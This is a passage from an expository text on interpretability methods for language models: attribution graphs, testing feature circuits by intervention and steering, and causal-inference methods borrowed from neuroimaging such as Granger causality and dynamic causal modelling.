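The scores in a sparse feature circuit are approximate because the computation between features is nonlinear. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues obtain exact arrows by removing the nonlinearity. They replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder and hold two other nonlinear parts of the model at the values recorded on the prompt. These are the *attention patterns* (the weights each head gives to earlier tokens) and the scaling factors that normalise the stream. They also add the transcoder's errors back in, so that the output on the original prompt is unchanged. The path from one feature to another, without passing through a third, is then linear, and the arrow between them is

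contribution = activation of the source × weight

The weight is the sum over all such routes from the source's decoder directions to the target's encoder direction, including routes through attention heads. It is fixed for a given prompt but can differ between prompts because their attention patterns differ.

The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the candidate next tokens. Each feature has a separate node for each token on which it is active. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds such graphs for selected tokens of a model's written reasoning.

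#### One feature's input as a sum

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Suppose a feature promoting "Austin" receives the following inputs on that prompt (the numbers are invented).

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
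|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for Texas | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Feature for naming a capital | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Feature for another state | 2 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| The token "Dallas" | | | 0.5 |
| Error nodes | | | 0.8 |
| The feature's own bias | | | −0.3 |
| **Total input** | | | **5.0** |

The sum gives the feature's input exactly, but the feature is active only when that input exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 2.5, removing the Texas feature's direct contribution leaves an input of 2.0, so the activation falls from 5.0 to 0, which is more than the arrow of 3.0. Removing the contribution of the feature for naming a capital leaves 3.4, so the activation falls by exactly 1.6.

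#### Pruning and supernodes

A prompt can have thousands of active features, so researchers keep only the most influential. They take the absolute value of each contribution and scale the arrows into each node to sum to 1. In the example, the absolute contributions from other nodes add up to 6.5, so the Texas arrow becomes 3.0/6.5, or 46%. To find a node's influence on the output, they multiply the shares along each path to the output and add up the products. This uses the same kind of matrix inverse as total effects in a path model, but because the shares are absolute values, paths with opposite signs can't cancel.

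*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to Gemma 3 with images. It keeps nodes until they account for 80% of the influence and arrows until they account for 98%, and it limits each graph to 7,500 features and ten candidate next tokens. A graph for a simple question about an image takes 20 minutes on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

Even a pruned graph can have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group features with similar meanings and roles into *supernodes* by hand. In the Dallas example, several features related to Texas become one Texas node. The simplified graph has two paths to "Austin", one from "Dallas" through Texas and one from "capital" through naming a capital. Grouping also helps with feature splitting. However, the grouping depends on the researcher's judgement, and a different one could suggest a different account of the same computation. Lindsey and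 colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### What frozen attention leaves out

An attention head computes its pattern from the features on the tokens it compares, so a feature can affect a later token by changing how much the head attends to each token. Attribution graphs leave out this effect because they freeze the attention pattern. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to an earlier token and reads a value of 7 from it, which adds 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 to a later feature's input. A feature K on the earlier token contributes nothing to the value of 7, but without K the head's weight on that token would be 0.1. Ablating K in the real model would reduce the 5.6 to 0.7, but the attribution graph would have no arrow from K to the later feature.

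The problem is most serious when the main question is why the model attended to one token and not another, as when it has to pick the right option in a multiple-choice question. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in an image-generation model, still freezes the attention patterns and calls explaining them "a separate, harder problem".

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues took up that problem in 2025, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. If a head's query and key are both sums over features, its score for two tokens, before normalisation, is a sum over pairs:

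score = Σ (activation of i on the later token) × (activation of j on the earlier token) × s(i, j)

Here s(i, j) is a weight-based score like Liu and Deng's, but it counts only the features active on the prompt. Kamath and colleagues also identify which heads carry each arrow. Their method explains an attention score by pairs of features acting together, which an ordinary graph with one source per arrow cannot represent. The head then converts its scores into weights that sum to 1, so a higher score for one token also reduces the weight on the others.

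*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes attention easier to trace by further training GPT-2 to have much sparser attention patterns. Across ten pruned graphs, accounting for 90% of the attribution required 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. However, the graphs describe the retrained model, which may not work in the same way as the original.

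### Grammatical number, tested with full-size changes

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, returned to subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M but measured the arrows by intervention. They used pairs such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park". To test an arrow, they set the earlier feature to its value in the other sentence and recorded the later feature. The strength of the arrow is

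strength = (value after the change − original value) / (value in the other sentence − original value)

For example, suppose a plural-verb feature is 8 in the plural sentence and 0 in the singular one. If changing an earlier feature in the plural sentence reduces the plural-verb feature to 2, the strength is (2 − 8)/(0 − 8) = 0.75. This is also the average strength they report for an arrow from a plural-noun feature in the first layer to a plural-verb feature in the last. They compute a second strength for changes in the opposite direction, from singular to plural.

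An arrow from a feature to the verb is measured with the same formula, but the later feature is replaced by the model's preference for singular verbs. This preference is the average log ratio of the two verbs' probabilities across 367 pairs such as "is" and "are", with more weight on verbs the model is likely to use. Using many pairs makes it less likely that a feature scores well because of something specific to one pair, such as tense.

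Testing every possible arrow would have taken too much computation. Solinsky and Pakhomov first selected features whose activations differed clearly between singular and plural sentences, and used gradients to find candidates. They then kept features whose strength on the verb was above 0.2, and measured arrows only among those, again with a cutoff of 0.2. When an arrow's effect could also travel through other features, they restored those features to their original values and repeated the test. If the strength fell below the cutoff, they removed the arrow as indirect.

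#### What they found

Almost all the features that matter for grammatical number mark plural nouns, and the model seems to treat a noun as singular when they are inactive. One such feature is in Pythia's embedding layer, which produces the values the model starts from. Its effect on the verb had a strength of 0.64 when a plural sentence was changed to singular, and 0.21 when a singular sentence was changed to plural. Gemma-2-2B showed the same asymmetry. Llama-3.1-8B also relied mainly on plural features, but its main one worked at least as well for changing singular to plural.

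In Pythia, one route runs straight from the subject to the last word before the verb. A longer route first passes through the word after the subject, and along it the plural noun suppresses a feature that would otherwise suppress a plural-verb feature. This plural-verb feature then appears on every later word of the clause, even where it causes mistakes. In "The boys that the mother…", the next verb should agree with "mother", and removing the feature from the last word increased the model's preference for a singular verb.

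Some features affected the verb but had no arrows to or from any other feature in the graph. Solinsky and Pakhomov call them "mystery" features and don't say how many there were. Such a feature could act through the reconstruction error, which accounts for 10 to 20% of the variance in most of their dictionaries, or through features they had already excluded. It could also act through many later features, each too weakly to reach the cutoff for an arrow. Ten such effects with a strength of 0.1 each could add up to a large one. The arrows therefore leave out some of the influence that the graph's features have on the verb.

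#### What gradients and interventions missed

Gradient-based searches missed some important features. One search, limited to the 60 strongest candidates, missed two plural-noun features for one sentence type, even though changing them by a realistic amount had a strong effect on sentences of that type. In Gemma and Llama, the gradient search missed important features in the embedding layer, so Solinsky and Pakhomov tested every feature there directly, 16,384 in Gemma and 32,768 in Llama. They attribute the misses to gradients that shrink as they pass back to the early layers. Marks and colleagues had also found attribution patching least reliable in early layers, so they used integrated gradients.

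An intervention can also exaggerate a feature's role. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature that consistently promoted plural verbs when they activated it in sentences such as "The man that the dog sees". In normal use, its activation in these sentences followed the grammatical number of "dog", not "man", so the model wasn't using it to choose the verb. They concluded that researchers should also check whether a feature's ordinary activations match its supposed role.

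They could not explain the attention patterns with dictionary features. They trained a dictionary on the queries and keys of the attention head that carried much of the plural information to the last word, then ablated the dictionary's features one at a time. About 11.0% of the features reduced the arrow's strength by more than half, compared with 11.6% of random directions.

### Dictionaries trained for sparse connections

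The graphs above need pruning because ordinary dictionaries leave each feature with many weak inputs. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik et al., 2025) discourages this during training. It trains one dictionary on an MLP's input and another on its output, and penalizes the gradients between their features, so that most input features have little effect on any given output feature.

A *sparsely connected transcoder* goes further and removes connections completely. Training starts from the weight-based connections between all pairs of features and learns a mask that sets most of them to zero, so each feature can take input from only a few earlier ones. The connections are the same for every prompt, and no one has to choose a threshold afterwards. The mask needs a very large amount of memory because it has one entry for every pair of features. The method also takes the attention patterns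 from the original model, so it does not explain them either.

In early results with Pythia-70M, many features and connections make sense, but a large share of the features are never active, and allowing fewer connections increases the reconstruction error. Feature splitting also makes the graph larger. If the dictionary has separate features for elephants, cats and lizards, a later feature that responds to animals needs a connection to each of them.

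*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* keeps all the connections but trains each layer's features to predict those of the next. In the first of two training stages, up to 64 features can be active at once, and they learn to predict the next layer's residual stream. The limit then falls to 32. The method uses the next layer's dictionary to convert the predicted stream into features, then compares them with the features active there. Training takes about 1.5 times as long as it does for an ordinary SAE.

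In eight models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-2B, features in adjacent layers corresponded more closely than in the sparse dictionaries used for comparison. The training largely optimizes for this correspondence, and the paper treats ablation and steering as the main independent evidence. In the ablation tests, importance was concentrated in the most active features. These tests measure each feature's effect on the output, so they don't show whether changing a feature in one layer changes the features it predicts in the next. Ablation could check this for any pair of features by using the original model to compute the next layer.

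## Testing a feature graph against interventions

Researchers can test a graph built from ablations or gradients by checking its predictions about further interventions. The simplest prediction is that the language model can still do its task with everything outside the graph switched off. Recorded activations alone cannot test such a graph, as they can a path model, because it does not imply any correlations.

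### Faithfulness and completeness

*Faithfulness* is the share of a behaviour that survives when only the graph's nodes are left working. Let m(M) be the average output measure for the intact model, m(∅) the average with every node ablated, and m(C) the average with every node outside the graph C ablated. Marks and colleagues, who ablate a node by setting it to its average, define

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

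*Completeness* is the same ratio for everything the graph leaves out, with the graph's own nodes ablated:

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A completeness score near 0 means the graph is complete, because little of the behaviour remains when the graph is ablated. Suppose the model's preference for the right verb is 4 with nothing ablated, 1 with everything ablated, 2.5 with everything outside the graph ablated, and 1.6 with only the graph ablated. Faithfulness is then (2.5 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.50, and completeness is (1.6 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.20.

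The two numbers need not add up to 1. In the cases below, the graph contains feature a but not feature b, and ablation sets a feature to zero.

| Output | Activations | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 3 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| The larger of a and b | 4 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| max(0, a + b − 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, b is a backup for a, and the graph would look complete if faithfulness were the only test. In the third row, the model needs both features, and neither has any effect alone. Faithfulness can also exceed 1 if the graph omits nodes that work against the behaviour, so an average of 1 over many prompts may combine values such as 0.2 and 1.8.

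Published values for sparse feature circuits vary widely, and the relative-clause graphs described earlier reach only 0.21. The routes in those graphs may be real, but a reader has no reason to think the model relies mostly on them.

These figures also concern only the nodes. When the researcher ablates everything outside the graph, the remaining nodes still influence one another along every connection in the model, including those the graph omits. In the running example, B = 2A + u and C = 0.5B − A + v, and the prompt gives A = 3, B = 7 and C = 5.5. A graph with the arrows A → B and B → C but no A → C contains all three nodes, so the node test leaves C at 5.5 and the graph passes.

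To test the arrows, the researcher must cut the connections that the graph omits. Computing C with the real value of B but with A ablated to 0 gives 0.5 × 7 − 0 + 5 = 8.5. The error of 3 comes entirely from the missing arrow from A to C.

### Influence through error nodes

Some of a graph's faithfulness may come from its error nodes, as it did in the circuits of Marks and colleagues. A graph can therefore be highly faithful and still leave much of what it preserves unexplained.

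*Circuit Tracing* measures the problem with two scores. The *completeness score* is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and tokens rather than errors, with more weight on influential nodes. It is unrelated to the completeness defined above. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that travels from the input tokens to the output entirely through features.

The second score is stricter because errors accumulate along a path. In the invented Dallas example, error nodes supplied 0.8 of a total absolute input of 6.5, or 12%. If every feature on a three-step path received 12% of its input from error nodes, the completeness score would be 0.88, but only 0.88³ = 0.68 of the influence on the output would originate outside the error nodes. Researchers should compute both scores before pruning, because pruning can delete error nodes too.

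### Replacement model against original

An attribution graph describes a replacement model built from transcoders. With the errors added back, that model is bound to agree with the original on the prompt being traced, so evidence about its mechanism has to come from a change to the prompt's activations:

1. Choose a feature and a new value for it, and compute from the graph how much each later feature should change.
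2. Make the same change in the original model, with its own MLPs, attention and normalisation free to respond.
3. Encode the activations of later layers with the same dictionary, and compare the observed changes with the predicted ones.

The two can differ because the transcoders compute something else from the changed input, because the errors would have changed, or because attention changed. The comparison would reveal the missing arrow from feature K in the earlier attention example.

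Checking only the output is a weaker test of the graph. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features in the Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This supports the role of the Texas node, but the model would have given the same answer if information about the state had affected the output through a different path from the one in the graph. Recording the intermediate features would help distinguish between the possible paths.

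### Five forward passes of GPT-2 small

A graph can pass such checks and still explain little. David, who had traced the chains behind "Copyright (C" in GPT-2 small, later led an unsuccessful project to explain single forward passes of that model using the method of Marks and colleagues.

Each node's score was the feature's activation times the gradient of the loss, and each arrow's score estimated what the earlier feature contributed to the loss through the later one. For arrows that skip a step, the project subtracted the effects of routes through the nodes in between, leaving the direct effect.

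The project tested the feature graph by starting from the output and working backward. If the last feature before the output doesn't account for the next token, no earlier feature can.

| Prompt | Likeliest next token | What the top feature promotes |
|---|---|---|
| "Copyright (C" | ")" (82%) | Closing parentheses, forms of "be" |
| "The biggest name in basketball is Michael" | "Jordan" (81%) | Surnames of various Michaels |
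| "Make America Great" | "Again" (95%) | Capitalised transition words |
| "To be or not to be, that is the" | "question" (6%) | "Question" |
| "Good morning starshine, the Earth says" | "hello" (9%) | Code |

David counts the first and fourth as successes. This standard is strict, since a feature for the surnames of people named Michael does explain why the model gives such a surname, though not which one. The arrows are more disappointing. For each successful feature, the strongest sources in the three preceding parts of the model were one feature for casual exclamations and two with no clear meaning. Two of the three sources were the same for both features, so those two can't explain why the model closed a parenthesis in one case and wrote "question" in the other.

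The scoring may partly explain the poor result. It counts a feature's whole activation as its contribution, so features that are active on almost any text can rank high. Their contributions would cancel out in the paired sentences that Marks and colleagues mostly use. David instead attributes the result to dictionaries that each approximate the model at one point, and expects cross-layer transcoders to do better. The project did not test this, and five prompts in one small model are not enough to settle the question.

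### Do observational coefficients predict steering?

Regression takes much less compute than intervention, so it would be useful if the coefficients at least ranked features correctly. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) compared regression with intervention for measuring features' effects on a model's answer.

Let h be the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, d a feature's decoder direction scaled to length 1, and F the log-probability of the correct answer, in standard deviations for the task. The feature's score on a prompt is s = d · h. Guo and colleagues compute

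β = cov(s, F) / Var(s)

T = average of (F(h + εd) − F(h − εd)) / 2ε

α = average of d · ∇F(h)

The regression coefficient β is the difference in F associated with a one-unit increase in s in the recordings. T is the change in F per unit of steering when the researcher steers up and down by ε, a quarter of the standard deviation of s. The *attribution* α is an estimate of T computed from the gradient.

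They estimated β within groups of prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length, because otherwise most of the coefficient would have reflected differences between answers or lengths. The eleven tasks included country capitals, antonyms, addition and indirect object identification. They used 7,063 prompts to choose the ten active features with the largest coefficients for each task, and 1,755 others to measure all three quantities. Each model had one SAE at one layer.

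| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-task pairs | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Size of β relative to T, median | 130 | 270 | 400 | 300 |
| The same ratio for β and α if only noise separated them | 33 | 63 | 100 | 63 |
| β and T have opposite signs | 50% | 43% | 21% | 40% |
| Opposite signs where β and α are both clearly nonzero | 6 of 16 | 10 of 27 | 0 of 15 | 6 of 22 |

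The coefficients are 130 to 400 times too large, but not all of that is bias. Each group held at most eleven prompts, so β is very noisy, and a noisy estimate of a tiny effect is usually far too large. The third row of figures shows what Guo and colleagues found when they simulated noise alone. The observed ratios are about four times as large as the simulated ones. When tested individually, 177 of the 380 pairs showed a significant gap, and β was larger in magnitude than α in every one.

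The signs should be interpreted more cautiously. If β differed from α only by noise, 48 to 49% of the pairs would still have opposite signs. The observed share is the same in GPT-2 and lower in the other models. The evidence for real reversals comes from the 22 of 80 pairs in the last row, none of which is in Gemma-2-9B.

Attribution matched the sign of the steering effect in all 380 pairs and its size almost exactly. Steps this small mostly check the calculus, because a typical one changed the probability of the answer by less than 0.1%. Larger steps are a better test. With steps equal to each feature's highest recorded activation, attribution still had the right sign for at least 93% of these pairs, compared with 50 to 76% for the coefficient. At five times that strength, the steering effect differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size in 39 to 60% of pairs.

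#### Why the two differ

Guo and colleagues show that the gap between the regression's prediction and the attribution is the exact sum of three terms, and give a small example of each:

- Two activations are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. Regressing on the first gives a coefficient of 1, but changing the first alone has no effect.
- An activation x is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the output is x³. The line through the two points has a slope of 1, while the gradient at each point is 3.
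- An activation x is 0 or 2, the output is x²/4, and the intervention sets x to zero. The size of the change and the gradient are both larger when x is 2. The regression predicts an average change of −0.5, and the attribution is −1.

In the last example, the regression estimate is correct. Setting x to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and changes nothing on the rest, so the true average effect is −0.5. Attribution is exact only for small changes, and a full ablation is often a large change.

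In the real models, attribution nevertheless predicted the effects of ablating single features far better than the regression did. It got the sign of nonzero effects right in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for the regression. Many of the regression's errors occur because it uses only the last token. If a feature is active only on earlier tokens, the regression predicts no change, which counts as a wrong sign.

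Recordings show how the output varies only along the directions in which the activations varied, and better estimation cannot remove this limit. In the small groups of prompts used here, more than 99.9% of the typical steering step lay outside those directions, so many different networks could have produced the same recordings and responded differently to steering. More prompts would reduce this problem, but steering produces combinations of activations that text may never produce.

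#### What follows for path coefficients

These ratios do not apply directly to the arrows of a path model. The regressions predicted the log-probability of an answer, whereas an arrow predicts another feature. Their predictor was the stream's projection onto a direction, which is rarely zero, while path models use the sparse activation. Each regression also had only one predictor, and adding the right ones can correct a coefficient, as adding A did for the effect of B on C in the running example. A path model could therefore do much better than these coefficients did.

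Features that always occur together, nonlinear responses and influence from unrecorded tokens also distort path coefficients. A large coefficient is therefore weak evidence of a large effect until someone has steered the earlier feature and recorded the later one in the real model. The fidelity score of Meherab and colleagues does not provide that evidence because it is computed without rerunning the model. If the regression used averages over a prompt's tokens, the intervention should change the earlier feature on every token where it is active, and the measured outcome should be the change in the later feature's average.

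### How an intervention can mislead

Interventions have faults of their own, and several experiments from 2026 show how large these can be.

#### Strength

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, varied the strength of steering in Qwen3-1.7B. One feature is labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it is most active on phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts". They added multiples of its direction to the residual stream at layer 20, where the average norm is about 1,577, and asked the model about its identity. Each column covers 96 responses.

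| Multiple added | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer whether the feature was suppressed or amplified. A graph based only on suppression would therefore have a positive arrow from the feature to disclaimers, while one based only on amplification would have a negative arrow. At +500, the model often wrote in a contemplative voice, with phrases such as "I ponder on the nature of thought".

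Part of this effect occurs because steering damages the text. At +500, only 12 of the 96 responses were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering, although the usual check for looping text flagged none of them. A feature in Gemma-2-2B gives cleaner evidence. Steering it by −200 reduced the share of responses with disclaimers from 97% to 61%, and every response used a collective "we", while the text stayed about as varied as before.

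Strong steering damages the model's output by pushing activations outside their usual range, and almost any direction has this effect. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added random directions to Qwen at a strength of 1,000, the variety of the model's vocabulary fell to 65% of normal, the same drop as with a feature direction at that strength. A later feature that changes under strong steering may therefore be responding to the general disruption rather than to the steered feature.

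#### Compensation

An ablation can miss a real influence when another part of the model compensates. Suppose C = A + B and a later layer computes B = max(0, 4 − A). When A is ablated from 4 to 0, B rises from 0 to 4 and C stays the same. If B is held at its original value of 0, C falls from 4 to 0. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found this kind of compensation between attention layers in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect.

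Related features in the same layer can also substitute for one another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features in Qwen (philosophy of mind, self-disclaimers and wonder), both individually and together. Suppressing any one of them at −500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. With all three suppressed, some answers kept the layout of a recipe but were filled with meaningless codes. The interventions in the first three rows below distort the residual stream by about the same amount, and the one in the last row has the same strength as the one in the first.

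| Intervention | Responses with placeholder codes |
|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy feature alone | 1 of 90 |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five sets of three unrelated features | 0 of 360 |

The contrast with random directions is clear, but seven is a small number of responses, and the contrast with the single feature is weaker. Removing the unrelated sets also made 8 to 54% of responses degenerate by the usual check, compared with 4% for the original three. So the experiment shows that removing these three features together causes a distinctive kind of damage, which ablating them one at a time would have missed. For a feature graph, this means testing related features as a group before concluding that none of them has an arrow to a later feature.

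#### The comparison value

Setting a feature to zero (zero ablation) and setting it to its average (mean ablation) are different experiments. If a feature has an activation of 10 on a tenth of the tokens and 0 elsewhere, its average is 1. Zero ablation changes only the tokens where the feature is active, while mean ablation also raises the activation from 0 to 1 on the other nine tenths. In Gemma-2-2B, Guo and colleagues found that the regression's prediction and the attribution had opposite signs for 11% of pairs under zero ablation and 29% under mean ablation.

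The measured effect of removing a feature also depends on which run is used for comparison. If replacing the stream with the SAE's reconstruction lowers a logit by 1.2, and removing the feature from that reconstruction lowers it by a further 0.3, comparing with the original model would attribute the whole drop of 1.5 to the feature. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* by comparing reconstructions with and without the feature, but the result then describes the reconstructed model. Guo and colleagues keep the reconstruction error in place, which stays closer to the original model.

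#### Context

Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded the change in every next-token logit, using three kinds of dictionary on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. If a feature had one fixed effect, these changes would all point in the same direction, but few features behaved that way. The changes more often fell along a few directions for features tied to facts, such as a city's country, and mostly scattered for features tied to operations, such as copying a word from the prompt.

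Averaging over prompts can hide large effects that fall on a different target each time. In one of the copying tasks, a sequence of random words recurs and the model must repeat the word that followed it the first time. Suppose ablating a copying feature lowers the right answer's logit by 4 on each of 100 prompts with different answers, and leaves the other logits alone. The average change in any one of those logits is then only 0.04. If a graph averages effects over prompts, its arrow from this feature to a later feature for a particular word would be just as weak, although the model's answer depends on the copying feature every time.

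The figures for copying word sequences are based on only four or five selected features per dictionary, while those for cities and countries are based on thousands.

#### Features that steer but have no ablation effect

Ablation and steering can also disagree completely. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) trained SAEs on a toy model with 22 known features packed into eight dimensions, and matched each known feature to the closest direction in the dictionary. A match was causally inert if the dictionary feature was never active when the known feature was present. This was true of 2 of the 22 matches in a well-trained dictionary and 17 in a poor one.

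Some of the inert features could still steer the toy model. Suppose two known features have opposite directions, d and −d. A single dictionary feature with direction d matches both but is active only for the first. When the second is present and the activation vector is −3d, ablating the dictionary feature changes nothing because it is already at zero, but adding 3d removes the second feature. The graph would therefore show a strong arrow from the dictionary feature if effects were measured by steering, but no arrow if they were measured by ablation.

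The proportions in a language model are unknown. Bal tried 83 concepts in GPT-2 small and found close matches for only seven, one of which was inert.

### A protocol

The procedure below requires a finished graph and a set of prompts that were not used to build the graph, choose its features or set its thresholds.

1. Write down a prediction for each arrow to be tested, with a size, a sign and a range. Do the same for a random sample of absent arrows between features that the layer order would allow to interact.
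2. State whether each arrow stands for a direct or a total effect, and freeze the features in between if it is direct.
3. Change the earlier feature to values it takes on real prompts, including its value on a contrasting prompt. Use at least three strengths in each direction, and note where the effect changes sign or stops growing.
4. Repeat the change with 50 or so random directions that alter the residual stream by the same amount, and with several unrelated features that are active on the same tokens.
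5. Ablate related features together as well as singly, and give results for both zero and mean ablation.
6. Run the original model, and record the later features as well as the output. At every strength, also check the text for repetition and the model's performance on unrelated tasks.
7. Report the spread over prompts along with the average, and publish the predictions that failed.

Suppose a graph has arrows from A to B and from B to C, and none from A to a past-tense feature D. The predictions might look like this:

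| Arrow | Prediction | Result that counts against the graph |
|---|---|---|
| A → B, 0.5 per unit | Lowering A by 2 lowers B by 1 | B falls by less than 0.5 or more than 1.5 |
| A → C, only through B | C falls, but not if B is frozen | C changes with B frozen |
| A → D, absent | D changes no more than it does for random directions | D changes more than it does for all 50 random directions |

If A had no more influence on D than a random direction has, its effect would still exceed those of all 50 random directions about once in 51 tests, so a few failures among 100 absent arrows are expected. Testing only a handful of absent arrows gives little evidence about the rest. A graph of 90 nodes can have up to 4,005 arrows. If it has 300, and 100 randomly chosen absent arrows all pass, the true failure rate among absent arrows could still be 3%, or about 110 missing arrows.

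## How interventions in language models differ from those in neuroimaging

Neuroimaging researchers can seldom test whether one brain region influences another by changing the first and observing the second. For most of the past three decades, they have instead tried to infer the direction of influence from recordings, using methods that some studies of feature graphs now borrow.

### Path models of PET images

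In 1994, Anthony McIntosh and Francisco Gonzalez-Lima described how to apply structural equation models to brain images. Their data came from positron emission tomography (PET), which uses a radioactive tracer to map activity averaged over a minute or more. A researcher correlates the activity of several regions across people, draws arrows only between regions that anatomists have found to be connected by nerve fibres, and estimates a path coefficient for each arrow.

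In neuroimaging, anatomy limits which way the arrows in a causal graph can point, as layer order does in a feature graph, but it limits them much less. Fibres usually run both ways between two areas of cortex, so anatomy often permits both arrows. PET images also contain no information about which region responded first.

Razi and Friston (2016), in *The connected brain*, define effective connectivity as a parameter of a model meant to explain the observed correlations. An estimate of it, like any path coefficient, is therefore only as good as the model.

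### Granger causality

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) produces a new image every few seconds or faster, which gives researchers a time series for each brain region. *Granger causality* uses the order of events in these series. Region 1 "Granger-causes" region 2 if the past of region 1 improves a prediction of region 2 that already uses region 2's own past. The usual measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the prediction's error variance without region 1 to its error variance with region 1. If adding region 1 reduces the error variance from 1.0 to 0.8, the measure is ln(1.0/0.8) ≈ 0.22.

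One signal can help predict another without influencing it, just as a barometer falls before the rain but does not cause it, an example Razi and Friston give. fMRI makes influence harder to infer because it measures the oxygen in the blood near active neurons (the BOLD signal), which peaks about five seconds after the activity. Wen, Rangarajan and Ding (2013), in *Is Granger Causality a Viable Technique for Analyzing fMRI Data?*, list three obstacles: blood flow responds faster in some regions than in others, the scanner samples slowly, and the signal is noisy. If blood flow responds a second later in region 1 than in region 2, region 1 can appear to follow region 2 even when region 1 drives region 2. *BOLD Granger Causality Reflects Vascular Anatomy* reports a pattern of this kind, with the estimated directions of influence following the blood vessels.

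Faster scanning reduces the problem of slow sampling. Lin, Ahveninen and colleagues (2014), in *Increasing fMRI Sampling Rate Improves Granger Causality Estimates*, sampled the brain every 100 milliseconds, 20 times as often as usual, while volunteers did a simple visual and motor task. Granger causality then detected the relations they expected. But faster scanning still measures blood, so it doesn't remove differences in the speed of the blood response. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers often want to know how Granger causality changes between two conditions. A vascular delay that is the same in both conditions should distort that comparison less than it distorts a single estimate.

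### Dynamic causal modelling

Karl Friston, Lee Harrison and Will Penny took a different approach in 2003 with *dynamic causal modelling* (DCM). A DCM has one equation for the hidden neural activity and another for the signal it produces. In the form that Razi and Friston give, the state equation is

dx/dt = (**A** + Σⱼ uⱼ**B**ʲ)x + **C**u + w

Here x lists the activity of each region, u lists the experimenter's inputs, such as a picture or an instruction to pay attention, and w is random fluctuation, which the 2003 version left out. The matrix **A** contains the connections between regions. Each **B**ʲ gives the change in those connections when input j is on, and **C** gives the direct effect of the inputs on the regions. The observation model is

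y = h(x, θ) + e

where y is the recorded signal, θ is the set of parameters and e is measurement noise. The function h represents the slow conversion of neural activity into blood flow and then into the BOLD signal.

Suppose a picture drives region 1, which drives region 2, and attention strengthens the connection between them:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u₁

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + (0.4 + 0.3u₂)x₁

With the picture on (u₁ = 1), region 1 settles at 1. Region 2 settles at 0.4 without attention (u₂ = 0) and at 0.7 with it (u₂ = 1). The coefficient of 0.3 belongs in **B**, which is needed in addition to **A** to determine whether attention changes the influence of one region on the other. In *Causal Modelling and Brain Connectivity in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Friston (2009) discusses the related question of whether attention affects visual responses through connections from higher areas or from the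 senses.

To answer such a question, a researcher writes down several models and computes the *evidence* for each one. This is the probability of the recordings under that model, averaged over the parameter values considered plausible beforehand. Evidence is higher for models that predict the recordings accurately and lower for models that are needlessly flexible. The number of candidate models grows very quickly with the number of regions. Three regions have six possible arrows and therefore 64 graphs, while ten regions have 90 possible arrows and about 10²⁷ graphs. Wang and Qiao (2026), in *Identifiable Signed Causal Learning via Latent Stochastic Differential Equations*, count this among the reasons classical DCM works only for small networks.

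#### The best of several models

Gabriele Lohmann and colleagues criticized the method in *Critical Comments on Dynamic Causal Modelling* (2012). One of their main objections was that model comparison selects the best candidate without showing that it is adequate. If two models are equally plausible beforehand and have log evidences of −300 and −305, the first has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%. That probability would be the same if both models predicted the data far worse, with log evidences of −1,300 and −1,305. They also objected that researchers compare only a few of the possible models and so may leave out a better one.

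In a 2013 reply, Friston and two colleagues defended model comparison as the ordinary way to test hypotheses and argued that evidence is meaningful only relative to an alternative. They did not consider the large number of possible graphs an objection to the method, because a researcher should compare only the few that answer a scientific question.

That is a good defence of what the evidence measures, but it doesn't answer most of the first objection. The 99.3% probability is conditional on the list of models compared, and a reader who sees only that figure may take it as support for the model itself. Including a model with no connections helps a little, although that model is easy to beat. Reporting how much of the signal the winning model explains, or how well it predicts new scans, would be more informative.

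### Tests on simulated brains

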